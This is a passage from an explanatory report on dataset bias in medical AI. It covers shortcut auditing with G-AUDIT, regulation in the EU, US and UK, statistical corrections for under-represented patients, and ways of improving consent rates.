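### Auditing a dataset before training

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built G-AUDIT, a tool that searches a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, 2025). Chest drains, for example, were a shortcut that helped models to recognise a collapsed lung. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (July 2026) reported that the work had appeared in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*.

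The tool takes each recorded attribute, such as a patient's age or the year of a photograph, and makes two measurements. The first is the attribute's utility, which is how much it reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the diagnosis Y across the whole dataset, and H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the attribute A is known. The result is then adjusted for chance and for the number of categories. If the share of cancers is the same in every year, the year has a utility of zero.

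The second measurement is detectability, or how well a model can predict the attribute from the image. The tool trains a separate model to do this on part of the data and tests its predictions on the rest. Cancer can alter an image and also be more common in older people, so a model might appear to detect age when it is only detecting cancer. To prevent this, the tool can train separate models on malignant and benign images. An attribute that scores high on both measurements is a likely shortcut, because it helps predict the diagnosis and the model can detect it.

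Drenkow and colleagues tried the tool on a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the photograph | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original height of the image | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original width of the image | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image size mattered more than anything about the patients, probably because they indicate which clinic took the photograph and with which camera. ICT&health describes how this can mislead a model. One clinic mainly treated people at high risk of skin cancer, while the other treated skin problems in general. The clinics used different cameras, and one often placed a ruler beside the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, and then do badly on photographs taken with a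 phone.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers added an artificial mark to the images and made it about as informative as the real attributes. When they trained a model on these images and tested it on others in which the mark always pointed to the wrong diagnosis, the AUC fell by about 0.2. The test was deliberately extreme, because real shortcuts are harder to detect than the mark and seldom point to the wrong diagnosis every time.

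The tool also works on text and tables. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as a missing temperature reading. In a set of doctors' notes, medical specialty was more informative about two kinds of stigmatising language than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of patients in the children's clinics were Black, and all patients in obstetrics and gynaecology were female, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

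A low utility score does not show that a group is well represented. Suppose a dataset contains 990 people with light skin and 10 with dark skin, and 20% of each group have cancer. Skin colour does not help predict the diagnosis, so its utility is zero, even though ten people are far too few to learn from. If the dataset contained nobody with dark skin, the utility would still be zero, because an attribute that is the same for everyone cannot predict anything. Likewise, consent has no utility in a dataset made up entirely of people who agreed, however different the people who refused may have been. The researchers also left out photographs with any missing attribute, so the patients with the least complete records had no effect on the result.

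G-AUDIT therefore complements the comparison with the population but cannot replace it. It is good at finding differences between clinics, or between machines, that nobody thought to check.

### Needs and doubts that leave no record

All these checks work only if someone has recorded the relevant characteristic. Hospitals almost never record whether a patient had unanswered questions about the use of data, or was too unsure to decide. Alderman and colleagues list about twenty attributes that dataset makers might need to describe, including age, disability, language and caste. The list doesn't include information needs or uncertainty, but it is open-ended, so a dataset maker could add them.

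Checking by race or sex will not find these patients indirectly unless they are more common in one race or sex. Suppose that a fifth of men and a fifth of women are very unsure about their illness, and that a model has a sensitivity of 50% for unsure patients and 90% for the rest. Its sensitivity is then

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

for both men and women. The audit reports no gap between the sexes, yet the model misses half of the sick patients who are unsure. The figures are invented, because nobody has measured how well a clinical model works for such patients.

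Partial records would be easy to make. The German emergency nurses already noted when a patient did not feel able to consent, and one more question could have shown whether the patient was exhausted or still had unanswered questions. The longer questionnaires that nurses use to measure needs and uncertainty would be more reliable, but would probably cover fewer patients. Totals would show how many people were lost for each reason, but researchers would need to link the answers to medical outcomes to see how a model performs for those people.

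### When recording a group harms it

More detailed records also carry risks. Giebel and colleagues interviewed 17 German experts, including doctors' and patients' representatives, developers and lawyers. One, an ethics committee member, saw "a bit of a paradox" in collecting data on minorities. A representative dataset needs data from as many minorities as possible, but collecting it means classifying people, which can create new forms of stigma. The danger that someone could re-identify members of small groups also came up in the interviews.

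Alderman and colleagues note that in some countries a record of a person's sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment or execution. They recommend publishing only totals where individual data would put people at risk. This protects patients better, but a developer who has only totals cannot measure a model's accuracy in the affected group or examine combinations such as older women from one minority.

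A field for uncertainty could prejudice doctors against patients, because a doctor who read "unsure" or "declined research" in a record might see the patient as difficult. The doctors' notes that Drenkow and colleagues audited came from a project on language that hints at disbelief, such as a remark that a patient "claims" to brush their teeth twice a day. Keeping the reasons for refusal in a separate log that doctors don't see would avoid much of this risk.

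### The European Union

Most of the steps described so far are voluntary, but Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes several of them compulsory for high-risk systems. These systems include medical device software that needs approval from an outside body, as most software that informs diagnosis or treatment does.

The data used to train and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. The Act sets no numerical threshold for representativeness, but it requires the data to have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the developer intends the system to be used, and to take account of the place and setting. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, take steps to correct those biases, and identify gaps in the data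 that would prevent compliance.

EU law treats data on ethnicity and health as sensitive. Article 10 allows developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Developers must restrict access to the data, not pass them on, and delete them once they have corrected the bias. Deletion limits the risk of stigma but could make it hard to repeat the check years later, when the patients or the software have changed.

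Article 10 does not mention people who refused consent or never answered. Developers must document how and for what purpose the data were collected, so the documentation should show that a consent procedure was used. If they know that few Arabic speakers agreed, and the system will serve Arabic speakers, they must address the gap whatever its cause. But the article does not expressly require them to find out how many people refused. The permission to use sensitive data does not help much either, because it gives developers no right to obtain records from a hospital whose patients refused.

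The timetable for applying these duties to medical devices has become uncertain. The Act as adopted sets a start date of 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this until 2 August 2028 at the latest and allowing wider use of sensitive data to counter bias. A month later it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where Article 10 would no longer apply to them directly. On either timetable, Article 10 does not yet bind medical device makers in December 2026.

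### The United States

American law puts the duty on those who use the software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, which include nearly all hospitals. In 2024 the health department issued a rule applying this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", which include both AI models and paper flowcharts.

The rule prohibits discrimination through any such tool on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. From May 2025, it also required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use these characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one they find.

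This search would miss the algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need, because race was not one of its inputs. It would also miss X-ray models that take only an image as input. The general prohibition still covers these tools, but the hospital has no specific duty to look for them.

Patients who did not consent are not a protected group under Section 1557, but the rule becomes relevant if those missing from the data are disproportionately old, disabled or of one national origin, which can include people who speak little English. Such harm is usually unintended, and under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies are to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended unequal effects. A hospital whose model works poorly for Turkish speakers because few of them consented is therefore unlikely to attract much attention from federal enforcers.

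Hospitals also need to know what data a purchased model was trained on. A separate federal rule on health software, HTI-1, was meant to provide this information. Since January 2025, it has required developers of certified electronic record systems to give users a standard set of facts about the predictive tools they supply, though it does not require those tools to be fair. These facts include the criteria for including patients in the training data, how well the data represent different groups, whether anyone tested the tool on outside data, and any measurements of fairness.

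The inclusion criteria should show that a dataset contains only consenting patients. There is no separate item for how many people refused, could not decide or were never approached, so a hospital could learn that consent was required but not how much that requirement had distorted the data.

In December 2025 the office that administers HTI-1 proposed removing these disclosure requirements as part of a wider effort to reduce regulation. Writing in November 2026, Runquist says federal requirements are being narrowed and urges hospitals to demand the information directly from vendors. His paper provides a pre-purchase checklist and model contract clauses. A large hospital group could use these to ask for the number of refusals, which no federal rule has required vendors to disclose. Small clinics have less power over vendors, and Runquist proposes fewer steps for them.

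### The United Kingdom

Britain has no direct equivalent of Article 10. In 2021, its medical device regulator and those of the United States and Canada jointly published guiding principles, including that datasets should represent the intended patients. Under NICE's evidence standards for digital products, companies should also consider health inequalities and reduce bias. Neither document is legally binding.

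The Equality Act 2010 requires NHS hospitals, like other public bodies, to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity between people with and without characteristics such as disability, age and race. A hospital that buys a decision-support system should therefore consider how the system will affect these groups. This duty concerns how the hospital makes its decision and does not specify which data to examine or how accurate the system must be.

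New rules may follow from the recommendations that a national commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare published in September 2026. The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that studies ethnic inequalities in health, released a paper on race equity at the same time, according to its *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026). The Observatory based the paper on a meeting of experts in July. It wants the NHS to involve patients from diverse communities early, both to make AI fairer and to build trust. Early involvement could reveal the questions that lead people to withhold their data, which an audit of the finished dataset would not.

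Developers in England can already get some of the figures they would need on patients who object to the use of their records. The NHS publishes the number of people who have used the national opt-out, by age, sex and area. These totals can show whether a dataset is likely to have lost more older people than younger ones, but they do not include the reasons for opting out.

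## Correcting the data and the model

Developers who find that a group is under-represented can try to compensate by changing how they use existing records, how they train the model or how doctors act on its predictions. These corrections don't add the missing patients to the data, so most of them depend on an assumption about what those patients are like.

### Giving some patients more weight

Inverse-probability weighting counts each included patient more heavily the less likely such a patient was to be included:

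weight = 1 / probability of inclusion

In the earlier example of a hospital with two groups, the calculation is as follows.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the data | 480 of 800 | 40 of 200 |
| Probability of inclusion | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Weight | 1.67 | 5 |
| Weighted number of patients | 800 | 200 |
| Weighted share of the data | 80% | 20% |

Training on the weighted records therefore gives mistakes in group B the same importance as they have among all the hospital's patients.

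The price is a loss of precision. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of patients in a representative sample that would give equally precise results:

(Σ w)² / Σ w² = 1,000² / (480 × 1.67² + 40 × 5²) ≈ 429

The hospital has 520 records, but weighting reduces the effective sample size to about 429. Estimates for group B alone become no more precise because they still rest on 40 people, and one unusual patient in B now counts as five.

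Weighting by group also assumes that the members of B who consented resemble those who did not. In the example of selective consent, only 4 of the 40 sick patients in B agreed, compared with 40 of the 160 well ones. Each of the 44 patients included, out of 200, gets a weight of 4.55, so the 4 sick and 40 well patients count as about 18 and 182. Weighting therefore leaves the share who are sick at 9.1%, although the true share is 20%.

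Weights of 10 for the sick and 4 for the well would give the right answer. To calculate them, the hospital would have to know how many people in B are sick, including those who refused consent. A registry or an anonymous count could supply that total, which would be enough if consent in B depended only on illness.

Selection often depends on information that the model never sees. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, simulated a disease that doctors confirm only in the patients they choose to test. Some cases show up in the model's input, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), while doctors suspect others only from symptoms or blood tests. Doctors therefore test a patient with a normal-looking ECG mainly when something else worries them.

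Their figures imply that, among patients whose input looks most normal, doctors' choice of whom to test multiplies the odds of hidden disease by about six in the tested group and cuts them to about a fifth in the untested group. For the most abnormal input, doctors test 90% of patients regardless of symptoms, so the odds stay the same. A model trained on the tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign. When 70% of cases were hidden and testing was fully targeted, the model's AUC among untested patients was 0.38, which is worse than guessing.

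Weights based only on the model's inputs did not prevent this reversal. The ranking rose back above chance when the weights were based on the true probability of being tested, which took into account information that only doctors had. A simulation can provide these probabilities, but hospitals rarely know them.

### UK Biobank and its healthy volunteers

The best-known attempt to reweight a volunteer dataset involved UK Biobank, which holds health data on about half a million people. Between 2006 and 2010 it invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69, and 5.5% took part. They were healthier and better off than those who did not, a pattern known as healthy-volunteer bias.

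*Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compares the volunteers with census records of people of the same ages in the same areas. The census had a 95% response rate, so it describes the invited population well. The paper estimates each volunteer's probability of taking part from about ten characteristics recorded in both sources, including education, ethnicity, region, housing and self-reported health, and from combinations of these.

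| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

Volunteering had also distorted the relationships between characteristics, which matter more for a predictive model. In the raw data, people born before 1950 were slightly less likely than younger volunteers to report poor health, but in the census they were about five percentage points more likely than younger people to report it. A model trained on the raw data to predict poor health from age alone would have given the older group the lower risk.

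Weighting removed an average of 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no characteristics. This figure somewhat overstates how well weighting works, because the researchers had used the same characteristics to calculate the weights. When they recalculated the weights without the two characteristics in each relationship, weighting still removed about 69% of the bias.

The correction removed most of the dataset's statistical power. The 491,268 volunteers provided as much information as about 157,000 people in a representative sample, or 32% of the original number. *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* (Van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2025) applied the weights to genetic studies of ten traits and found that standard errors rose by 40% to 87%. The number of genetic variants with a clear link to body mass index fell from 1,205 to 127. Some of the lost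 links may have been false, and others may be real but too weak to detect in the smaller effective sample.

Weighting can give a few people a very large influence on the results. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* describes an earlier set of UK Biobank weights that ranged from 0.02 to 50.01, so the person with the largest weight counted about 2,500 times as much as the person with the smallest.

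These studies corrected statistical relationships and did not test a clinical prediction model. The weights also miss any cause of volunteering that the census does not record, such as personality. Such gaps can matter when researchers use weights to estimate a model's error in the wider population. When Liu and colleagues weighted on only some of the causes of selection, their estimate was too optimistic in 71% of tests on simulated data and 18% of tests on records from a large American research programme. Where selection is strong or the sample is small, they advise caution about using a model at all until researchers can collect more data.

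### Copied and synthetic patients

Oversampling repeats the records of a small group until it is as large as the biggest one. It affects training in much the same way as weighting and has much the same limits. Synthetic data add invented patients who resemble the real ones. A method called SMOTE creates them by interpolating between similar records, and newer methods train a neural network to generate them.

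Kumar and Rose (2026), in *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness*, tested weighting, oversampling, SMOTE and a neural generator on models that predict which patients with heart failure will die in hospital. They trained the models on 43,663 hospital stays in Boston or 23,566 at Stanford, and tested them on 37,008 later stays at Stanford. No method consistently raised the AUC within racial and ethnic groups, and some lowered it.

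Group sizes help explain why. The Boston data contained 45 stays by Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 29,614 by white patients. Balancing the two groups by oversampling means repeating each of the 45 records about 658 times, which gives chance features of those few stays a great deal of influence on the model.

Weighting and oversampling raised one type of model's sensitivity and precision (the share of alerts that are correct) by up to 15 percentage points for some groups. With other models, the neural generator raised sensitivity by 4 to 13 points for some groups, but only at a fixed threshold of 50%. When Kumar and Rose chose the threshold based on accuracy instead, the models still missed nearly all the deaths.

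In the simulations, every method only added noise when risk factors had the same effects in both groups. When the effects differed, weighting, oversampling and SMOTE improved the ranking of patients in the under-represented group, while the neural generator helped much less. Developers therefore have little reason to use a complicated generator before trying simple weights.

Marchesi, Micheletti and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Generative AI mitigates representation bias and improves model fairness*. Their generator learned from the records of both Black and white patients with sepsis, then produced synthetic records for Black patients until the groups were equal in size. The model predicted whether a patient's blood lactate, a sign of how severe the illness is, would be above a danger level.

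| Patients | AUC without synthetic records | AUC with synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.569 | 0.620 |
| White | 0.652 | 0.643 |
| Both groups | 0.611 | 0.629 |

The gap narrowed significantly, with little loss of performance for white patients. But an AUC of 0.62 is poor, and the study compared the generator with no correction, so it does not show that the generator was better than simple weights. Marchesi and colleagues want any finding from synthetic data confirmed on real data, and warn that synthetic data must not discourage efforts to include under-represented groups.

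*SynthCraft* describes a case in which synthetic patients made models worse. After a tool added synthetic records by ethnic group to an American health survey, models for identifying who had had a heart attack became less accurate, both overall and within groups. The original models already performed well and fairly evenly across groups, so there was little to gain. *Who's afraid of synthetic data?* notes that careless use of synthetic data can harm minority groups even while overall results improve, so a developer who looked only at the average would mistake this for success.

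Synthetic records cannot fix selective consent either. A generator trained on the 44 consenting patients in group B would produce hundreds more records, and about 9.1% of them would still be of sick patients.

### Training for the worst-off group

Instead of minimising the average error, worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation, looks for the model f whose highest group error is as low as possible:

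minimise over f: max over g of E_g(f)

Suppose one version of a model makes errors on 10% of patients in group A and 30% in group B, and another on 12% and 20%. In the hospital's raw data, where B makes up 7.7% of records, the first version has the lower average error, at 11.5% against 12.6%. Worst-group training would favor the second because its highest group error rate is 20%, compared with 30% for the first. In this example, the second version is also better for the hospital's actual patients, with an average error of 13.6% against 14.0%.

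The groups can be defined by something other than ethnicity or sex. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. A combination that was rare when a hospital collected its data may become common later.

During training, the method steadily increases the weight of whichever group has the largest error. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) describes two ways this can fail. A model may memorise the few patients in a small group, or training may concentrate on one difficult group and neglect the rest. Memorising is a particular danger with large models, according to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). Once a model has memorised a small group, its training error on that group is almost zero, so the method stops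 giving the group extra weight, even though the model may still fail on new patients from that group.

In an experiment on non-medical data, *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) found that the approach substantially improved results for a minority on which ordinary training had failed almost completely.

Results on health records have been less encouraging. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, tried several versions of worst-group training, along with balanced sampling and a separate model for each group. They used five prediction tasks from three hospital databases, the largest with 212,140 patients. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training on everyone's data. In one exception, balanced sampling made predicted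 risks of death more accurate for Black patients.

The group with the largest error may not be the one under-represented in the data. In the largest database, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. The model's error was mostly higher where deaths were more common, so a method that targets the largest error may focus on a group whose outcomes are harder to predict. Pfohl and colleagues tried adjusting for this, with little success.

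More recent comparisons of imaging models also find that special methods add less than their inventors hoped. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested a dozen methods on seven image datasets, two of them of skin disease. Most did not reliably beat ordinary training once the researchers had tuned its settings carefully. Training on altered copies of the images did narrow gaps without lowering accuracy. (These were real photographs with changes to their appearance, not synthetic patients.)

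*Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) found no significant difference between six approaches in how much accuracy varied across groups. One version of a method for hiding signs of age and sex in the X-rays performed worst for the worst-off group.

### Adapting a general model to a hospital

A hospital can also adjust a general model with a fairly small set of its own records. This should help where local patients or equipment differ from those in the original data, provided the local records cover the people on whom the hospital will use the model.

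Schubert and colleagues adapted three ECG foundation models using data from patients at an American hospital whose doctors had referred them for catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models learned to predict which patients would need a stent or bypass within ten days. They did so fairly well among catheterised patients, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770.

The researchers then applied the models to 42,671 emergency patients who had received neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Nobody had examined these patients' arteries, so the researchers checked whether high scores predicted serious heart problems or death within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to do better than patients with lower scores. These events are an imperfect sign of missed disease, but the results for deaths alone were also worse than chance.

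A well-chosen label can matter more than local data. Models trained on catheterised patients in Chongqing, China, had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 on the same American emergency patients when the training label was a heart attack, but only 0.310 when it was unstable angina, which often does not show on an ECG.

Training a model on data from a hospital's own past patients does not guarantee good predictions either. In the heart failure study, models trained on earlier Stanford patients missed almost all deaths among later ones, while models from Boston identified more deaths but produced many false alarms.

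### Separate thresholds

Weighting by group could not correct for selective consent, but using a separate threshold for each group sometimes can. In group B, the model predicted a risk of about 4.3% for a patient whose true risk was 10%. A clinic that wants to follow up everyone with a risk of at least 10% could therefore keep that threshold for group A and use 4.3% for group B.

To calculate the 4.3%, the clinic again needs an outside source for B's true disease rate. The correction also assumes that illness reduced consent by the same factor throughout the group. If illness reduced consent mainly among the oldest patients, predictions for them would be further off than for others, and no single threshold would suit the whole group.

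*Software Fairness Dilemma* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested eight corrections, including a related technique that changes a finished model's decisions until error rates are similar across groups. The tests covered 44 tasks from five datasets, one of which concerned people's need for health care. Depending on the correction, the true positive rate (in medicine, the sensitivity) rose by a large amount for the worse-served group in 22% to 88% of tasks and fell by a large amount for the better-served group in 25% to 63%. Both changes tended to be bigger when fairness improved more.

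The researchers then applied the best correction only to the worse-served group. That group still gained and the other no longer lost, and the share of people selected rose by only about one percentage point. A clinic can do the same if it can see a few more patients, but with a fixed number of places, every extra patient from one group displaces someone else.

### Letting the system abstain

A system can also withhold its prediction and refer the case to a clinician when a patient is too unlike those in its training data. One possible rule is to withhold a prediction when it is effectively based on too few similar patients, by the measure described earlier. Referral assumes that the clinician has time to assess the case and will do so better than the model.

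It also depends on under-represented patients having unusual records. A Turkish speaker whose age, blood pressure and diagnoses are ordinary will seem well represented if the record has no field for language. In the example of selective consent, the sick members of B who stayed away may have similar recorded characteristics to the well members who agreed. The system would then give the sick members confident predictions that were far too low.

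When abstention works as intended, it burdens some groups more than others. Suppose a system abstains for 5% of the 800 patients in group A and 40% of the 200 in group B. It refers 40 people from A and 80 from B, so group B makes up a fifth of the patients but two-thirds of the referrals. If referral means a longer wait, B is worse off, even though the system may be equally accurate for everyone who gets a prediction. A hospital should therefore report how often the system abstains for each group, as well as how accurate its predictions are.

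### Making things equal by making them worse

Suppose the hospital's model has a sensitivity of 90% in group A and 60% in group B, and that 160 people in A have the disease. The hospital could equalise sensitivity by ignoring a random third of the alerts for A. Sensitivity would then be 60% in both groups, but 48 more sick people in A would go undetected, with no benefit to anyone in B.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls this levelling down, and argues that common measures of fairness encourage it because they count a smaller gap as fairer however it is achieved. Nobody would choose to ignore alerts at random, but training a model to close the gap may have a similar effect that is harder to see. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* points out that levelling down in medicine may breach the duty to do no harm.

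There are signs of this in clinical data. When Pfohl and colleagues trained models to improve predictions for the worst-off age group, predictions of death in hospital became less accurate, particularly for younger patients. The only benefit was that predicted risks matched actual ones slightly better among the oldest. In Chen and colleagues' results, by contrast, the worse-served group usually gained something from the other's loss. Such an exchange can be defensible when places in a programme are scarce, since withdrawing an alert from one patient frees a place for another. It is much harder to defend for a cancer diagnosis, because diagnosing one patient does not prevent another from being diagnosed.

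Tan and colleagues build the objection into their test. They count a correction as fairness without harm only if no group's error is higher than under well-tuned ordinary training:

E_g(corrected model) ≤ E_g(ordinary model), for every group g

Collecting more data from the missing group is the most direct way to meet this condition, because it can improve predictions for that group without making them worse for others. Pfohl and colleagues reached this conclusion after their corrections failed, and suggested either recruiting more patients or measuring something more informative about them. Kumar and Rose warn against using synthetic data as a substitute for real diversity.

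New data help only if they come from under-represented patients, not just from more volunteers recruited in the same way. Van Alten and colleagues accept deliberate over-recruitment of neglected groups if the recruits are representative of their own group and the dataset comes with weights that restore the population's proportions. Recruitment takes time, and a hospital that already uses the model has to decide what to do for group B in the meantime. A separate threshold for that group, or a rule for when the model should abstain, may be worth having, even if it is a poor substitute for the missing records.

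### What has to be on record

Several of these corrections are impossible unless somebody has recorded the characteristic that the missing patients share.

| Correction | Where the characteristic must be recorded |
|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | In the training data and in figures for the whole population |
| Oversampling or synthetic records for one group | In the training data |
| Worst-group training | In the training data and the data used to choose between models |
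| Separate thresholds | In the test data, and for each patient when the system is in use |
| Local adaptation | Nowhere, if the local records include enough such patients |
| Abstention | Nowhere, if such patients look unusual in the model's inputs |

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that worst-group training, which protects the known groups, does not directly control the error in a group that the developers did not label, and that this error may be higher than under ordinary training.

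This is a serious obstacle for patients who stayed away because they had unanswered questions or felt too unsure to decide, since hospitals rarely record either reason. Developers would have to rely on characteristics associated with these reasons, such as age, language or education. UK Biobank provides some evidence that this can help. Its weights removed about two-thirds of the bias in relationships between characteristics that the researchers had not used to calculate the weights. But the researchers could measure this only because the census had recorded those characteristics for everyone.

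## Changing how patients are asked and when consent is needed

Correcting a model cannot supply the records of patients who never answered a consent request. Hospitals can include more of these patients by making the request easier to answer. Lawmakers and ethics committees can also let researchers use records without waiting for an answer, which adds more of the missing patients but also some who would have refused.

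### Asking in person or by telephone

*Information Mode–Dependent Success Rates of Obtaining German Medical Informatics Initiative–Compliant Broad Consent* (Hans, Kleinekort and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of asking patients for broad consent at Freiburg, one of the four hospitals in the German emergency study. Nurses spoke to patients in the emergency department, on the ward after admission, or by telephone after discharge. Patients reached by telephone received the form by post and had to return it.

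| Where the nurse reached the patient | Patients | Gave a decision | Consented | Consented, as a share of all | Average conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 14 | 13 | 9 | 64% | 32 minutes |
| Ward | 28 | 27 | 23 | 82% | 32 minutes |
| Telephone | 109 | 52 | 36 | 33% | 9 minutes |

Telephone requests did badly mainly because more than half of the patients never returned the form with their decision, compared with two of the 42 patients whom nurses saw in person. Among patients who decided, 69% agreed in the emergency department, 69% by telephone and 85% on the ward. With so few patients, these differences could be due to chance.

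The researchers did not assign patients to the three methods at random. The nurses worked on weekdays from 8am to 5pm, so the method depended on when patients arrived and how long they stayed. Patients on the ward were ill enough to be admitted, which may have given them more reason to care about research. Consent rates were higher when conversations were longer, but 19 of the 24 people who refused did not want to hear the information at all, so the refusals may have caused the short conversations.

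Spending half an hour with each patient also takes a lot of staff time. The department had 11,842 visits in 86 days, so explaining broad consent to everyone in person would have taken about 73 hours of conversation a day.

Hans and colleagues conclude that this kind of recruitment can produce a representative sample of the department's patients, because the 151 people they asked resembled the others in age, sex and urgency. But they had already excluded 24 people who spoke too little German and 40 with conditions such as dementia, stroke or delirium, and they could not reach another 157. The 68 people who consented did not differ measurably from the 24 who refused, but a comparison of groups this small can detect only large differences. Women were more likely than men to leave the request unanswered.

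### Seventy metres down the corridor

Roschka, Leddig and colleagues (2022), in *Secondary use of health care data and left-over biosamples*, tested a smaller change at the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany. Some patients heard about broad consent from the clerk who had just admitted them. Others had to go to a room about 70 metres away, where a different staff member explained it. Staff rotas and queues decided who went where, so the assignment was close to random.

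All 157 patients who showed interest at the desk heard the explanation. Of the 211 interested patients whom the clerks sent to another room, 101 never arrived and four changed their minds once there, leaving 106. Nearly everyone who heard the explanation agreed, but the request was hypothetical, and 547 of the 915 patients invited had already shown no interest in the study. The loss on the way to the room is better evidence than the agreement rate because it reflects what patients actually did. Roschka and colleagues do not compare the patients who never arrived with those who did, so we cannot tell whether the walk mainly deterred frail, busy or indifferent patients.

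Patients may find it harder to refuse the use of their data if a doctor asks for consent during a medical appointment. For *Ethical, Legal, and Practical Concerns Surrounding the Implemention of New Forms* (2024), Wiertz and Boldt interviewed 13 German researchers, data protection officers, IT specialists and patient representatives. The patient representatives feared that such requests would put undue pressure on patients. Wiertz and Boldt recommend seeking consent outside appointments and training additional staff to explain how hospitals protect the data.

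In Greifswald, 62% of the patients who went to the separate room thought it was necessary to show that the research was independent of their admission, but none of those at the desk did. In the separate room, 17% of patients asked a question, compared with 5% at the desk. People willing to walk to another room may have been more curious, but patients at the desk may also have kept questions to themselves when others were waiting behind them.

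### Languages, plain wording and help with deciding

Freiburg would have asked 42% more people if it had been able to include all 64 patients it excluded for poor German or impaired capacity. That is an upper limit, since some of them could not have decided even with help. A patient who is delirious on arrival may be able to decide a week later, but a patient with advanced dementia will need a representative.

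In Greifswald, legal representatives could assist patients with cognitive disabilities, but only three of 261 participants had one with them. Allowing representatives to help is therefore not enough, and a hospital that wants to include such patients would have to contact their representatives separately.

The consent rates by language in Geneva give some indirect evidence that translation helps, but a translated form is no use to someone who cannot read. In *Beyond trust*, a study of marginalised groups in north-east England (Mulrine, Blell and Murtagh, 2021), some participants could not read in any language. The ethics committee allowed the researchers to accept spoken consent, and they used interpreters whom the participants trusted.

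Plainer leaflets may also achieve little by themselves. The hospital in Greifswald laid out the written information in the waiting area, but none of the 263 participants had read it in full and only nine had skimmed it. All of them found the spoken explanation helpful, and it took only five to eight minutes.

Wiertz and Boldt's interviewees suggested videos as well as spoken explanations. Song (2024), in *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, cites a study in which a multimedia presentation helped parents understand an endoscopy. But better understanding does not necessarily change who agrees, and Song doubts that simpler presentation can do much for genetic research whose future uses are unknown. *Patients’ and Members of the Public’s Wishes Regarding Transparency* (2023), a review of 178 articles, recommends avoiding technical terms,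 adapting the detail to the person and using several channels. It does not identify which of these methods would reach the most people.

### Consent that patients can adjust

Under dynamic consent, patients use a website to answer requests from individual studies and can change their minds later. Tiered consent lets them choose in advance which kinds of data to share and with whom. Either could suit a patient who is willing to help cancer researchers but does not want a company to see her psychiatric notes.

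Lu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Granular Sharing of De-Identified Data—But Will Patients Engage?*, built a prototype of such a website for American patients' de-identified records. They interviewed 16 health system leaders about it and surveyed 523 patients who had tried it, 85% of whom said they would use it. Older patients and those more worried about privacy were less willing. So were patients who understood health information better, which the leaders had not expected. Some of these patients felt that existing safeguards were enough or that they could protect their own data.

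These are stated intentions from patients at large urban teaching hospitals, so they are a poor guide to how many people would keep using the site. The leaders worried about patients over 75 and those who read neither English nor Spanish. One warned that if groups who distrust researchers withdrew their data, AI models trained on the rest would be biased. At one institution only 0.25% of patients currently opt out, but hospitals seldom publicise the option, so the rate may be low as much because patients don't know they can opt out as because they agree to share their data.

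Letting patients choose which kinds of data to share can also leave gaps in the records of those who take part. Fewer than 40% of patients were willing to share information about pregnancy with any type of organisation, while more than half were willing to share most other kinds of data. Some complications of pregnancy raise the later risk of heart disease. If a model treats a withheld complication as one that never happened, it could underestimate a woman's risk even though she is in the dataset.

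### When people have reason to be wary

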